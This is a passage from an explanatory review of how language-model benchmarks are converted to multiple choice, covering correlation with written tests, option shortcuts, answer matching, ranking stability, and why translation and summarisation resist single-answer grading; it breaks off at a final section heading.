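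The MMLU row makes the high correlations weaker evidence that the converted tests measure the same skills as the originals. MMLU has entirely different questions from TriviaQA, yet it tracked written TriviaQA about as well as the converted versions did. Models improve at many things during training, so scores on two tests can rise together even if the tests measure different skills. The BoolQ row shows that a different test doesn't always track the original this well. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, followed each model's progress on SQuAD fairly well but was no use for ranking the models.

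### How many models are behind the rankings

The paper describes eight models, but the numbers in the ranking column are consistent with five. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a correlation at least as strong. For a rank correlation of 0.90, it is about 0.04 with five models and 0.002 with eight. A rank correlation of 0.80 can't occur with eight models unless some tie, since the nearest possible values are 0.79 and 0.81.

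The p-values for the pooled correlations are consistent with a sample of 40 checkpoints. The only five models in the paper's list whose checkpoints add up to 40 are the two OLMo models, OLMo-2, Amber and Crystal, so these correlations appear to leave out the three Pythia models.

With five models, 0.90 means the two tests give the same order except for one neighbouring pair, which is swapped. Of the 120 possible orders, 5 match at least that well. The rankings are encouraging, but they would be much stronger evidence if they really covered eight models.

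### Why wrong options matter

Scoring only the correct answer takes the least compute of the formats, but it mostly failed. On TriviaQA, it ranked the models in almost the reverse order of the written test. The score leaves out the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers. Suppose the correct answer is Norway, and early in training a model gives Norway a probability of 0.10 and Germany 0.20. Later it gives Norway 0.08 and Germany 0.01. The model now gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one, but its score has fallen.

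GSM8K was an exception as long as the correct text included the working. Scoring only the final number reduced the correlation within models from 0.81 to 0.13, because a bare number has far fewer places than a worked solution for a model's improvement to show.

### Choosing between correct and faulty code

Many different programs can solve each HumanEval problem, so the benchmark doesn't fit neatly with the rule that a convertible task should have a single right answer. Even so, performance at choosing between a correct program and a faulty one had a within-model correlation of 0.86 with performance at writing programs.

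For a problem about counting the distinct characters in a text, the correct option turns the text into a set of characters and counts the set. The faulty option counts the characters first and then tries to turn that number into a set, which fails. Other correct programs exist, but the faulty option is still certainly wrong because it has a known bug.

Preferring the working version still doesn't show that a model could have written it. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) makes the same point about coding and writing in general. The random distractors came from solutions to unrelated problems, so a model could reject them without noticing any bug, yet scores with them tracked HumanEval just as well. The correlation may therefore reflect general progress with code more than any particular skill.

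The average also hides differences between languages. With faulty code as the distractor, the rank correlation was 0.80 or 0.90 for C++, Go, Java and JavaScript, 0.50 for Rust, and only 0.20 for Python, so a test can track progress on a task with many right answers and still be a poor way to compare models.

Researchers could in principle track a model's progress in translation the same way, by pairing good translations with damaged ones. Neither study tested this on translation or summarisation, and nobody seems to have published a training monitor that does it since.

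### How much time conversion saves

Zhang and colleagues needed seven hours to run Qwen1.5-32B on written GSM8K with three graphics cards, and 13 minutes to run it on GSM-MC, a 32-fold reduction in time.

Hangya and colleagues report an average saving of over 35 times, but it varies enormously between tests. These are their average running times for one checkpoint, over three sizes of Pythia:

| Test | Written (minutes) | Multiple choice (minutes) | Speed-up |
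|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.8 | 7.1 | 2.1× |
| TriviaQA | 30.5 | 2.3 | 13.4× |
| SQuAD | 71.7 | 12.9 | 5.5× |
| HumanEval | 114.9 | 0.9 | 130.6× |

The code test, HumanEval, accounts for most of the average speed-up, and without it the mean is 7 times. Running all four tests would take 23 minutes instead of 232. GSM8K speeds up least because the model has to process four complete solutions per question.

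Fraunhofer IIS's *Cheaper AI Evaluation During Training*, a summary from the researchers' own institute, also mentions savings of up to 176 times. That figure is for scoring correct code alone, a method that did not track how well models write code.

### Later comparisons

Newer conversions use stronger models to supply the distractors. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) converts MATH to multiple choice using wrong answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two other commercial models, drawing ten answers from each. The paper also removes the options from a generated multiple-choice maths test. This made the test harder, raising the error rate from 76.8% to 86.5%, but hardly changed how it compared models. The correlation that the paper uses to judge a benchmark's effectiveness fell only from 0.935 to 0.915.

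Results for questions about images are less consistent. *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports correlations of 0.85, 0.71 and 0.97 on three benchmarks between converted tests and free answers graded by a judge model. The corresponding correlations for a rule-based grader of the free answers were only 0.09, 0.19 and 0.00. Conversion can therefore be more accurate, as well as cheaper, than grading free answers with a poor grader.

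*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reaches a more negative conclusion with other image benchmarks. It uses Kendall's τ, which compares how two tests order each pair of models. On one benchmark τ was 0.67, which means that about 83% of pairs came out in the same order. On another it was 0.09, or about 55% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Showing each model its own free answer alongside the options raised most scores but did not consistently restore the ranking.

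### Monitoring progress and measuring ability

A benchmark used to monitor training needs a score that rises when the model improves and falls when something goes wrong. A benchmark used to measure ability has to support a statement about what the model can do, such as "it solves nine in ten school word problems". GSM-MC could be useful for monitoring even though a model that solves 93% of the problems in writing scores 61% on it.

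Even when used only to monitor training, a multiple-choice test can give a wrong picture of when a model improves. In the training study, scores on multiple-choice GSM8K with worked solutions rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while the written scores jumped late in training. A developer watching only the multiple-choice test would have missed the jump. To supplement occasional written tests, Hangya and colleagues predicted the next checkpoint's written score from its multiple-choice score, using both kinds of score from three earlier checkpoints. With plausible distractors, the average error was between 2.5 and 5.4 percentage points, which is accurate enough to detect a large change but not to distinguish models with similar scores.

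Very small models need a different measure, because they fail the ordinary tests in any format. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) reports that models with about a billion parameters did no better than chance on multiple-choice questions and scored under 3% on written mathematics and code. The paper instead uses bits per byte, which measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Lower scores are better. For example, if a model gives a four-byte answer a probability of 1/16, that is four bits over four bytes, or one bit per byte.

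This is close to the format that failed on TriviaQA, so it needs checking before anyone relies on it. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes the open model of that name, reports such a check. It used an easy suite scored in bits per byte to compare small models, and a main suite for larger ones. When one small model beat another on the easy suite, the main suite ranked them the same way. *Signal and Noise* (2025) offers a more general check, dividing the spread of scores between models by how much a model's score varies across its last few checkpoints. The higher this ratio, the more often a benchmark's ranking of small models matched its ranking of larger ones.

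Other developers still monitor their models with written tests. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) tracks how often a model solves a problem in one attempt and how often at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. The difference shows how many problems the model can solve, but not reliably, which a single multiple-choice answer can't show. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) follows nine checkpoints of a 30-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems to fix.

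Researchers can also save time without converting tests. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trains a small predictor, called a probe, to estimate how a checkpoint would score on written tests. Once the probe is trained, evaluating a base model takes 0.05 hours instead of 0.78. For reasoning models, which write the longest answers, the probe is about 232 times faster than the written test.

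## What does conversion distort even when the answer is short and unique?

Total scores on a converted test can closely match those on the written test even when many of the individual marks are wrong. Chandak and colleagues studied individual marks on questions with short, unique answers, which are the easiest to convert. Some lists of options let a model identify the correct answer without seeing the question. Even when the options don't reveal the answer, a model often picks the right one for a problem it can't solve when it has to write the answer itself.

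### Finding the key without the question

To look for shortcuts, Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on one part of each benchmark to pick the key from the options alone. They then tested it on the other part, again without the questions. If the options contained no clues to the key, the model would do no better than guessing. The last column below corrects for guessing in the usual way to estimate the share of keys the model could identify without luck.

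| Benchmark | Guessing (%) | Options alone (%) | Corrected for guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 19 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 51 | 46 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 | 83 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 | 91 |

SuperGPQA is an expansion of GPQA written with help from language models. MMMU-Pro's questions are about images, which the model wasn't shown either. TruthfulQA v2 covers common misconceptions, and GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up part of HellaSwag.

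Some giveaways are easy to spot. One MMLU-Pro question asks which components of eukaryotic cells are missing from bacteria. The key lists six structures, while each of the other nine options lists three. Another question asks for the total change in entropy when a gas expands. Nine options end in "J/K", while the key is "0" with no unit.

Removing shortcuts has proved difficult. As Raman and colleagues note, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja got almost 80% on the original TruthfulQA using a decision tree (a short series of simple checks) that had no access to the questions. TruthfulQA v2, released afterwards, has only one wrong option per question, yet Qwen3-4B still found the key 83% of the time. GoldenSwag leaves out HellaSwag questions with known flaws, but the trained model did even better on it. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options where MMLU has four, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the extra wrong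 options, and the key became easier to pick out. Chandak and colleagues suspect that machine-written options make shortcuts worse.

These results show how much information the options contain, which is more than a model would normally use. Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone without the special training and 41% with it. Raman and colleagues, who did no such training, found that MMLU-Pro was harder to exploit than MMLU for nearly all their models. In their experiments, the options revealed most about the answer on tests that people had written as multiple choice from the start. This is fairly encouraging for converted arithmetic, where the distractors are numbers much like the key, although a malformed distractor such as the 1/1.67 in MATH-MC can still help a model.

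### Agreement on single questions

Chandak and colleagues next examined how often different grading methods are right. They had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, write answers to the hardest problems in MATH, and used a rule-based program to determine which answers were correct. They then compared its results with those of other methods, using the existing multiple-choice version of the problems.

The measure was again Scott's π, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

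| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Likelihood scoring of the options | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately | 0.43 |
| Large judge model (DeepSeek v3), no reference answer | 0.72 |
| Small answer matcher (Qwen3 1.7B), with reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 as answer matcher, with reference answer | 0.98 |

Ordinary multiple choice did badly mainly because it gave the model credit for problems it had failed when it had to write its own answer. These cases made up 85% of the grading errors.

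A model that judges each option separately can't compare them, and it gets the point only if it accepts the key and rejects every distractor. This method put Qwen's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But with scores like these, a π of 0.43 means that about 28% of the verdicts were wrong. The total looked accurate because undeserved passes and undeserved failures almost cancelled out.

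Likelihood scoring produced verdicts that were almost unrelated to the correct ones. The method doesn't let the model write out its working, and the results from Lee and colleagues suggest that it works best for continuing ordinary writing.

The comparison somewhat favours answer matching, because the matcher grades the same written response as the rule-based program, while multiple choice requires the model to attempt the problem again. A model that took the written test twice would probably get slightly different questions right each time, so even an ideal multiple-choice test might score below 1. But this inconsistency should produce errors in both directions, and most of the errors here went one way. The figures also come from a single model of modest size.

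More recent commercial models show a similar mismatch. When partly correct written answers are excluded, Scott's π is about 0.17 for the questions about long audio recordings in *LongAudioSpan*, lower than on MATH.

### How answer matching works

Answer matching keeps the reference answer but shows the model only the question, without the options. For example, the question might be "Which was the first European country to abolish capital punishment?", for which the reference answer is Norway. The model can reason at any length before it marks its final answer. A second model, the matcher, then receives the question, the reference answer and the final answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. It should accept "the Kingdom of Norway" and reject "Sweden". The benchmark score is the percentage of answers the matcher accepts.

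A reference answer makes grading much easier, because the matcher only has to recognise a paraphrase or an equivalent number. A judge model without a reference has to work out whether the answer is right, which can be nearly as hard as solving the problem. This is why the 1.7-billion-parameter matcher did better than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek v3 did as a judge.

A rule-based program can't correctly grade answers in ordinary language, so Chandak and colleagues used human graders. Two of the researchers separately graded about 800 responses to MMLU-Pro and 800 to GPQA Diamond, from GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. They could use web searches and calculators. On questions that both graders thought were specific enough and had only one correct answer, the best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Even the small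 Qwen3-4B came close. Multiple choice and judge models without a reference answer agreed with the human graders much less. Over 80% of the mistakes made by two strong judge models were wrong answers marked as correct.

Using an extra model to match answers doesn't necessarily add to the cost. Across 17 models, answer matching with DeepSeek v3 cost no more than multiple choice, and with the smaller Llama 4 Scout it could cost less. This is because models write more when they see options, and the matcher's short output takes little compute by comparison. There is no saving over label scoring, where the model writes nothing.

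Vague and hedged answers are harder to grade. If the reference is "Norway", "a Scandinavian country" is compatible with it but doesn't name it, and "Norway or Portugal" adds a competing answer. The human graders were told to accept an answer with a different level of detail only if it included everything in the reference. That rules out the vague answer but doesn't clearly rule out the hedged one. The grading prompt in *Open-LLM-Leaderboard* is stricter, allowing extra information only if it doesn't conflict with the reference. A matcher also checks answers only against the reference, so if the reference is wrong, it will reject a correct answer.

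Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could learn to give wrong answers that the matcher marks correct. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores until someone tests this, because a model that excels only under answer matching would be suspicious.

If a question has several distinct right answers, the benchmark needs to supply all of them. That is easy for "Name a prime number between 10 and 20", which has four, but a paragraph has too many good translations to list. Chandak and colleagues say that answer matching doesn't suit translation, summarisation, theorem proving or coding. For such tasks they recommend using judge models with detailed grading criteria, or running the code.

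### Reasoning before or after seeing the options

A model that reasons before answering can use the options in ways that a model answering immediately can't. Raman and colleagues varied when the options appeared. In the usual format, models saw the question and the options together and reasoned before choosing. In another, they reasoned about the question alone, then saw the options and had to name a letter at once. For comparison, they also wrote answers without seeing any options.

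Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they could see the options while reasoning than when they wrote their own answers, and the gap was even larger for reasoning models. Some of the gap may come from the grading, since a rule-based program marked the written answers and could have missed correct ones. Guessing explains some of the rest, but not all of it.

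Strong models have less room to gain from seeing the options. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.3% when it had to write its own answers. On a four-option test, guessing at random on the questions it missed would raise that to about 83%, so seeing the options could add at most another 17 points. A small extra gain for a model like o3 therefore doesn't mean that it makes little use of the options.

Of the questions that reasoning models got right with options and wrong in writing, only about 23% have the harmless explanation that the model worked out an answer, found that it wasn't listed, and chose the closest option. A list can also help in other ways, as in Chandak and colleagues' entropy question. Without options, Gemma 3 27B calculated the entropy gained by the gas, about 2.9 J/K, but left out the equal loss from the surroundings. No option is 2.9, so a model that made this mistake with the list in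 view would have a reason to recheck its work.

Raman and colleagues added the option "No other option is correct" to make ruling out options less reliable. On a four-option test, it replaced the correct answer in a quarter of the questions and a wrong one in the rest. Most models lost 2 to 15 points when they reasoned first and then reasoned again over the altered options. When DeepSeek R1 70B chose the new option, it was right 85% of the time. But when the correct answer was missing, it chose the new option only 58% of the time.

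When reasoning models saw only the options, without a question, they chose the new option 56% of the time, although it was correct in only 25% of cases. Their written reasoning suggests that they often treated the item as a possible trick question. Harder distractors also didn't reliably stop models from exploiting the options, and for some models they made it easier. Raman and colleagues recommend scoring problem-solving and option choice separately, which requires questions that make sense without the options.

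### Removing options from existing tests

The opposite conversion, from multiple choice to written answers, shows how much models depend on the options. In *Open-LLM-Leaderboard*, scores were about 25 points lower without them. The paper started with 41,955 questions from nine benchmarks. GPT-4 sorted them by whether they could be answered without the options, then rated the doubtful ones from 1 to 10, which left 23,839. GPT-4 also graded the written answers, and agreed well with a human grader on a sample of 100.

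HellaSwag had by far the largest drop. Claude 3 Opus fell from 96.0% to 20.8%, and GPT-4 from 91.0% to 24.4%. Many continuations of a scene are plausible, so a grader with one reference ending will mark good answers wrong. The researchers left HellaSwag out of their final ranking for this reason. These are the averages over the other eight benchmarks, calculated from the published scores:

| Model | With options (%) | Written (%) |
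|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 65.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.3 | 62.5 |
| Mistral Large | 80.3 | 60.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.8 | 60.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 75.8 | 54.1 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns. Including HellaSwag moves GPT-3.5 ahead of Mistral Large on the written average, so a single benchmark without unique answers can change the ranking. The two formats agree less on individual benchmarks than on the averages. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Claude 3 Opus came first with options and third without them, behind GPT-3.5.

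*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* removed the options from its generated maths test, and this hardly changed how models compared on it. But the paper judged this against a human-made test that was itself a multiple-choice version of MATH. The result therefore shows only that the version without options agreed slightly less with a multiple-choice test, not which format better measures mathematical ability.

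*TRIAD* (2026), which tests how models handle ambiguity across different kinds of media, found a much larger drop. Removing the options from the same 327 questions reduced the models' scores by roughly a factor of ten. Scores fell far less for people who answered 100 of the questions in both formats, so the written task wasn't impossible. Even so, the paper treats its written scores as a lower bound on what the models can do, rather than as an ordinary ranking.

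### Whether rankings survive the errors

Someone choosing between models may not care if a test marks some questions wrongly, as long as the better model still comes out ahead. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* gives the mathematical case for this view. Suppose a share K of the questions is faulty, and a model scores p on those. Then:

observed score = (1 − K) × true score + K × p

If two models have the same p, the difference between their observed scores is (1 − K) times the true difference. If 20% of the questions are faulty, a true lead of 5 points shrinks to 4, but the better model still scores higher, apart from sampling error.

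The argument fails if one model benefits more from the faults. Suppose model A has a true score of 60% and model B has 55%, and 20% of the questions contain a shortcut. A gets half of those questions right and B gets 90%. A's observed score is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58%, and B's is 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 90 = 62%, so B ranks first despite its lower true score.

Some errors seem to have little effect on total scores. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) treats accuracy and sensitivity to option order as separate properties of a model. It describes a method that stops a model's choices from depending on the order and barely changes its accuracy. The error from exploiting the options varies more between models. Raman and colleagues found that reasoning models generally exploit the options more, so a multiple-choice test may favour them over models that don't reason.

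The best recent evidence that conversion can leave rankings unchanged comes from Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. They asked six chatbots, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, about that day's BBC news, with web search switched on. Across 850 pairs of results, the average score was 86.9% when the chatbots chose from five options and 70% to 71% when they wrote their own answers, depending on which of three judge models graded them. The chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats, whichever judge was used.

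Blind guessing explains less than half of that gap. A chatbot that could answer 70.7% of the questions without options and guessed the rest would score about 76.5% with them, 10 points below the actual average. Individual chatbots lost between 11 and 22 points when the options were removed. The weakest, GPT-4o mini, lost the most, which widened its distance from the others and helped preserve the ranking. The sample was also small, with at most 150 questions per chatbot and only 100 for Gemini 3 Pro, so it provides little evidence about models that are a point or two apart.

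Chandak and colleagues found that the ranking of their 17 models changed more, and some of the changes were statistically significant. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro when they had to write their answers, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up. They suggest that companies train these three models mainly for conversation, which would give them an advantage in writing answers. Using a different matcher did not significantly change the ranking.

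The results support using multiple choice to separate models of clearly different strength, especially models of the same kind. They don't support using it to choose between models of similar strength when only one is a reasoning model, or when their developers trained them for different purposes. Even when the ranking is stable, the scores can still be inflated. On GPQA Diamond, models lost more than 20 points when the options were removed, and the best of the 17 scored about 60%, so models still had plenty of room to improve on a test that looked nearly solved.

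### The questions that remain

A fair comparison of the two formats needs questions that work in both, and most of MMLU-Pro's don't. Chandak and colleagues' automatic filter kept about 5,500 of its 12,000 questions, and human graders approved 62% of the sample they checked. If that proportion held for all 5,500, about 28% of the original test would remain. Nearly two thirds of GPQA Diamond's questions remained.

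The filter also changes what the test covers. Questions with numerical answers usually make sense without options, so engineering, physics, chemistry and mathematics make up more of the filtered MMLU-Pro, and subjects such as law make up less. A model that is good at law and poor at physics could fall in the ranking even if the change of format didn't affect it. Keeping every question causes a different problem, because some can't be answered without the options. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B dropped considerably on the full MMLU-Pro when they had to write their answers, but not on the filtered version.

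Automatic filters can be too lenient or too strict. The filter in *Open-LLM-Leaderboard* kept 3,915 HellaSwag questions, but their scores for written answers later proved unusable because the questions had no unique answer. In a sample of 100 questions that the filter's first stage had rejected, about 40 would have worked without options, so the researchers added a second stage.

New benchmarks can avoid filtering by starting with suitable questions. Chandak and colleagues point to SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge whose makers asked for questions with "single, indisputable, short answers". Requiring such answers makes grading more reliable, but it still restricts the test to knowledge that can be expressed that way.

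In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a related problem in measuring whether AI can automate AI research. Most evaluations of this use tasks where success is easy to verify, and AI has improved rapidly on those. They see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced.

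A benchmark limited to unique answers can't detect a gap of that kind, because it leaves out tasks that have many acceptable answers. But a task that is hard to grade isn't necessarily hard to do. The research projects in those tests are long and difficult, whereas a translation may be a single sentence that a model handles well. High scores on short factual questions are weak evidence either way about how well a model translates.

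## Why do translation and summarisation have no single right option?

The German sentence "Das Treffen begann kurz nach Mittag" means that a meeting started a little after noon. Anyone who translates it into English has to make at least four choices:

- *Treffen*: meeting, gathering or get-together
- *begann*: began, started or got under way
- *kurz*: shortly or just
- *Mittag*: noon, midday, twelve or 12 p.m.

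The choices are independent, so there are 3 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 72 valid versions. The time can also come first ("Just after midday, the meeting started"), which doubles the total to 144.

Each further choice multiplies the total. The six-word sentence "The meeting began shortly after noon" has 72 versions, so a sentence four times as long, with as much room for variation per word, would have 72⁴, or about 27 million. One five times as long would have about 1.9 billion. These are rough estimates because the choices affect each other a little. For example, "gathering" suits a family better than a committee.

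### Counting the translations of real sentences

Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, tried to record every acceptable English translation of 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, which averaged 24 words. Annotators typed in all the alternatives they could think of for a short phrase, such as "prime minister", "premier" and "head of government". They then combined these sets into larger ones until they had covered the sentence. The result is a network in which every path from start to finish is a complete translation. These are the median numbers of paths per sentence:

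| Networks | From Arabic | From Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 1.5 million | 5.2 million |
| Two annotators | 47 million | 110 million |
| All annotators, kept separate | 21 billion | 26 billion |
| All annotators, phrases mixed | 210 billion | 850 billion |

Mixing lets a translation combine phrases from different annotators. In one example, "the approval level" came from one network and "practically" from another, so only the mixed network contained "the approval level was practically zero".

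The counts depend heavily on how the annotators worked. For Arabic, bilingual annotators who started from the original sentence produced a median of 770,000 paths each. Native English speakers who started from a good translation, and could look at three more for ideas, produced 590 million. Some paths are also bad English. Dreyer and Marcu showed three English speakers the paths closest to real human and machine translations, and all three rejected about 10% of them as ungrammatical.

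Two or three annotators spent a total of four to seven and a half hours on each sentence, but the networks still left out many good translations. An independent human translation differed from the nearest path in the network by an average of 19% of its words for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of the differences were trivial, such as an optional "the" or "this" in place of "that".

These translations don't share a short final answer that a program could check, unlike the many written solutions to the baker's problem. A translation may be right even if it is missing from a list of billions of translations.

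### What to include in a summary

A translator has to convey everything in the original, while the writer of a summary must first decide what to leave out. If an article makes ten points and the summary has room for four, there are 210 ways to choose them, even before deciding how to word them. Some selections are clearly worse than others, but several may be equally good.

People who summarise the same text produce quite different summaries. *Evaluating information content by factoid analysis* (Teufel and van Halteren) cites a 2002 evaluation of summarisation systems in which 542 pairs of human summaries had an average word overlap of 47%. *References Matter* (2025) compares human summaries in three collections using ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. Identical texts score 100, and the human summaries averaged 25 to 29 when compared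 with each other.

Low word overlap could just mean that people express the same facts differently. To find out, van Halteren and Teufel's *Examining the consensus between human summaries* compared the facts in 50 summaries, each about 100 words long, of a BBC report of about 600 words on the murder of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn. They split each sentence into small units of information. For example, "The police have arrested a white Dutch man" contains five: there was an arrest, the police made it, and the suspect is white, Dutch and male.

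Each summary contained 32 to 55 of these facts, and the whole collection contained 256. The table shows how many facts the writers agreed on and how long a summary containing only those facts would be.

| Share of summaries that include the fact | Number of facts | Length in words |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 3 |
| At least 90% | 5 | 6 |
| At least 75% | 11 | 20 |
| At least 50% | 19 | 47 |
| At least 30% | 45 | 104 |

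The three-word summary is "Fortuyn was murdered". Forty of the writers were Dutch students working in a second language, which may have added to the variety. The facts the writers chose still followed a clear order of importance, but a full-length summary had to include facts that most of them had left out.

A test builder who used one of these summaries as the answer key would be adopting one writer's priorities. Van Halteren and Teufel ranked the whole set by the facts each summary shared with a single reference summary, and repeated this with different references. The rankings from two different references had an average correlation of only 0.20, and for some pairs it was negative. Collecting more summaries doesn't quickly produce a complete list of acceptable content either. When Teufel and van Halteren added 20 summaries of an article about Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, the number of distinct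 facts was still growing with each new summary of either text.

Stricter instructions reduce the variety but don't remove it. In *Not Worth Mentioning?*, Zeldes, Conhaim and Levine (2026) studied 32 English documents, each with five summaries by writers told to stay close to the text. Of the clauses that contributed to any summary, the largest group contributed to only one of the five. The writers agreed more about which people and things to mention than about what to say about them.

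Language models also differ in which parts of a document they select as most important. In *The Sum of All Summaries*, Ai, Thronson and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 select the most important clauses in a document. Agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 1 means identical selections. If each model had picked ten clauses, they would have had four or five in common. Agreement rose to 0.72 when the models were given a summary and had to find the clauses behind it, a much more definite task.

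### Degrees of quality

Even in a complete list of acceptable translations, some would be better than others. Suppose the German original is "Der Sturm hat gestern alle Fähren zur Insel gestoppt", and an expert scores four English versions from 0 to 100. The last two columns show these invented scores as right-or-wrong marks, first accepting only the best version and then accepting anything above 50.

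| Translation | Score | Best only | Above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The storm stopped all ferries to the island yesterday. | 92 | 1 | 1 |
| B. Yesterday the storm brought all ferries to the island to a stop. | 88 | 0 | 1 |
| C. The storm stopped the ferries. | 60 | 0 | 1 |
| D. The storm stopped all flights to the island yesterday. | 30 | 0 | 0 |

If only A counts as correct, the slightly clumsy B gets the same mark as D, which names the wrong form of transport. If every option scoring above 50 counts, C gets the same mark as A despite leaving out the day and the destination. Suppose two models both choose A on half of such questions, and on the rest one chooses B and the other chooses D. Both score 50% when only A counts, but the average quality of their choices is 90 for the model that chose B and 61 for the one that chose D.

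A single quality score also leaves out the reasons for it. B is accurate and complete but awkward, C is accurate and fluent but incomplete, and D is fluent but inaccurate. The best of these depends on the purpose, so an editor who needs a five-word headline might prefer C.

Real ratings show similar trade-offs. In *References Matter*, three graduate students rated summaries of 48 documents, written by people and by four models, on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-4o had the highest average for consistency with the source, 4.61, but the lowest for coherence and relevance. A small Llama 3 model scored 4.71 for coherence, above the human average, but had the lowest score for consistency, 4.14. A summary chosen as the right option for its coherence could therefore be a poor choice for accuracy.

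*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division with more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Raters found the human summaries more informative and more faithful to the source, by 0.17 to 0.51 points out of 5, but found the GPT-5.4 and Claude summaries more coherent, by 0.13 to 0.25 points.

### The distractor dilemma

A multiple-choice test of translation or summarisation needs wrong options that are tempting but certainly wrong. Obvious errors make the test too easy. A model can rule out D from the single word *Fähren* ("ferries"), and it can rule out an ungrammatical option without using the German text.

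Smaller errors create the opposite problem, since a small change may leave the translation correct. "The storm halted every ferry to the island yesterday" changes three words of A and is just as good. Whether a change is an error can also depend on context that the question leaves out. "Gathering" is a fine translation of *Treffen* if friends are meeting for lunch, but an odd one if the original is about a board of directors.

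Test writers could also use other systems' outputs as the wrong options, as Zhang and colleagues did for arithmetic. But a translation that differs from the reference may be valid, and may even be better. At the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation, professional annotators judged systems and human reference translations on long, deliberately difficult texts. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the human translations reached the top group in only 6 of 15 language pairs. In the other nine, a test that used the human translation as the right answer could mark a model wrong for choosing a better one.

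The evidence on summaries is more mixed. In *References Matter*, raters typically scored the models' summaries above the human ones, but in a newer comparison by Liu and colleagues, the human summary ranked higher in 66% to 90% of pairings with each model. The difference may come from the material, because Liu and colleagues included very long documents, groups of documents and several languages. Even there, the human summary did not always rank higher, so a builder can't assume it is the best option on any particular question.

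A builder could pay experts to rate all the options beforehand and make the highest-rated one the key. The experts would probably agree that A is better than D, which is an easy comparison, but they might well disagree about A and B, which are only four points apart. Dropping the disputed questions would make the key more reliable but leave mostly easy comparisons, so the test would be least useful for separating strong models.

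### Faults that appear only in writing

A model that chooses from a list doesn't write any text, so the test can't show what it would have left out, made up or phrased badly. These faults matter to anyone who uses the model's translations or summaries.

Liu and colleagues looked for made-up information by splitting summaries into single claims and checking each against outside sources. They used four automatic methods, and on average the human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher than the models'. The researchers argue that information people add from outside the source is more often useful background, while models more often make something up. The models' summaries also kept closer to the order of the source, shortened it less and used a less varied vocabulary.

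People also invent things when they summarise. Of the 256 facts in the Fortuyn summaries, 87 weren't in the article, including the false claim that the police had arrested the suspect at the scene. A human summary used as the answer key would therefore need checking too.

The builder could test whether a model recognises an omission or an invented fact by putting one into a distractor. This would not measure how often the model makes the same mistake itself, or reveal other mistakes it makes that the builder hadn't thought of.

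### When one word has one right answer

The best argument for using multiple choice is that some of the many small decisions in a translation have a right answer. For example, "I bought a car. It is red." could become "Ich habe ein Auto gekauft. ___ ist rot", with *er*, *sie* and *es* as the options for the missing word. The right option is *es* because *Auto* is a neuter noun.

This works because the question fixes the rest of the translation. A translator could also have called the car *Wagen*, which is masculine, and then the right pronoun would be *er*. Chandak and colleagues say a question must be specific enough for the reader to infer a unique answer, and this one is because it supplies the first sentence.

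The narrower question again has only one right answer. That answer is easy to check, the distractors are certainly wrong, and only correctness matters. The options still reveal a good deal, since blind guessing succeeds a third of the time. In this example, a model could even find the answer from German grammar without reading the English.

Questions like this can still test specific points. Kocmi and colleagues report that even the best systems have trouble with gender choice and agreement in some language pairs. Researchers have built contrastive tests for such points, which check whether a model gives a correct translation a higher probability than a version with one deliberate error. A good result is evidence that the model handles that point, but the same model might still leave out part of the text when translating.

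## What happened when translation and summarisation were tested by choice?

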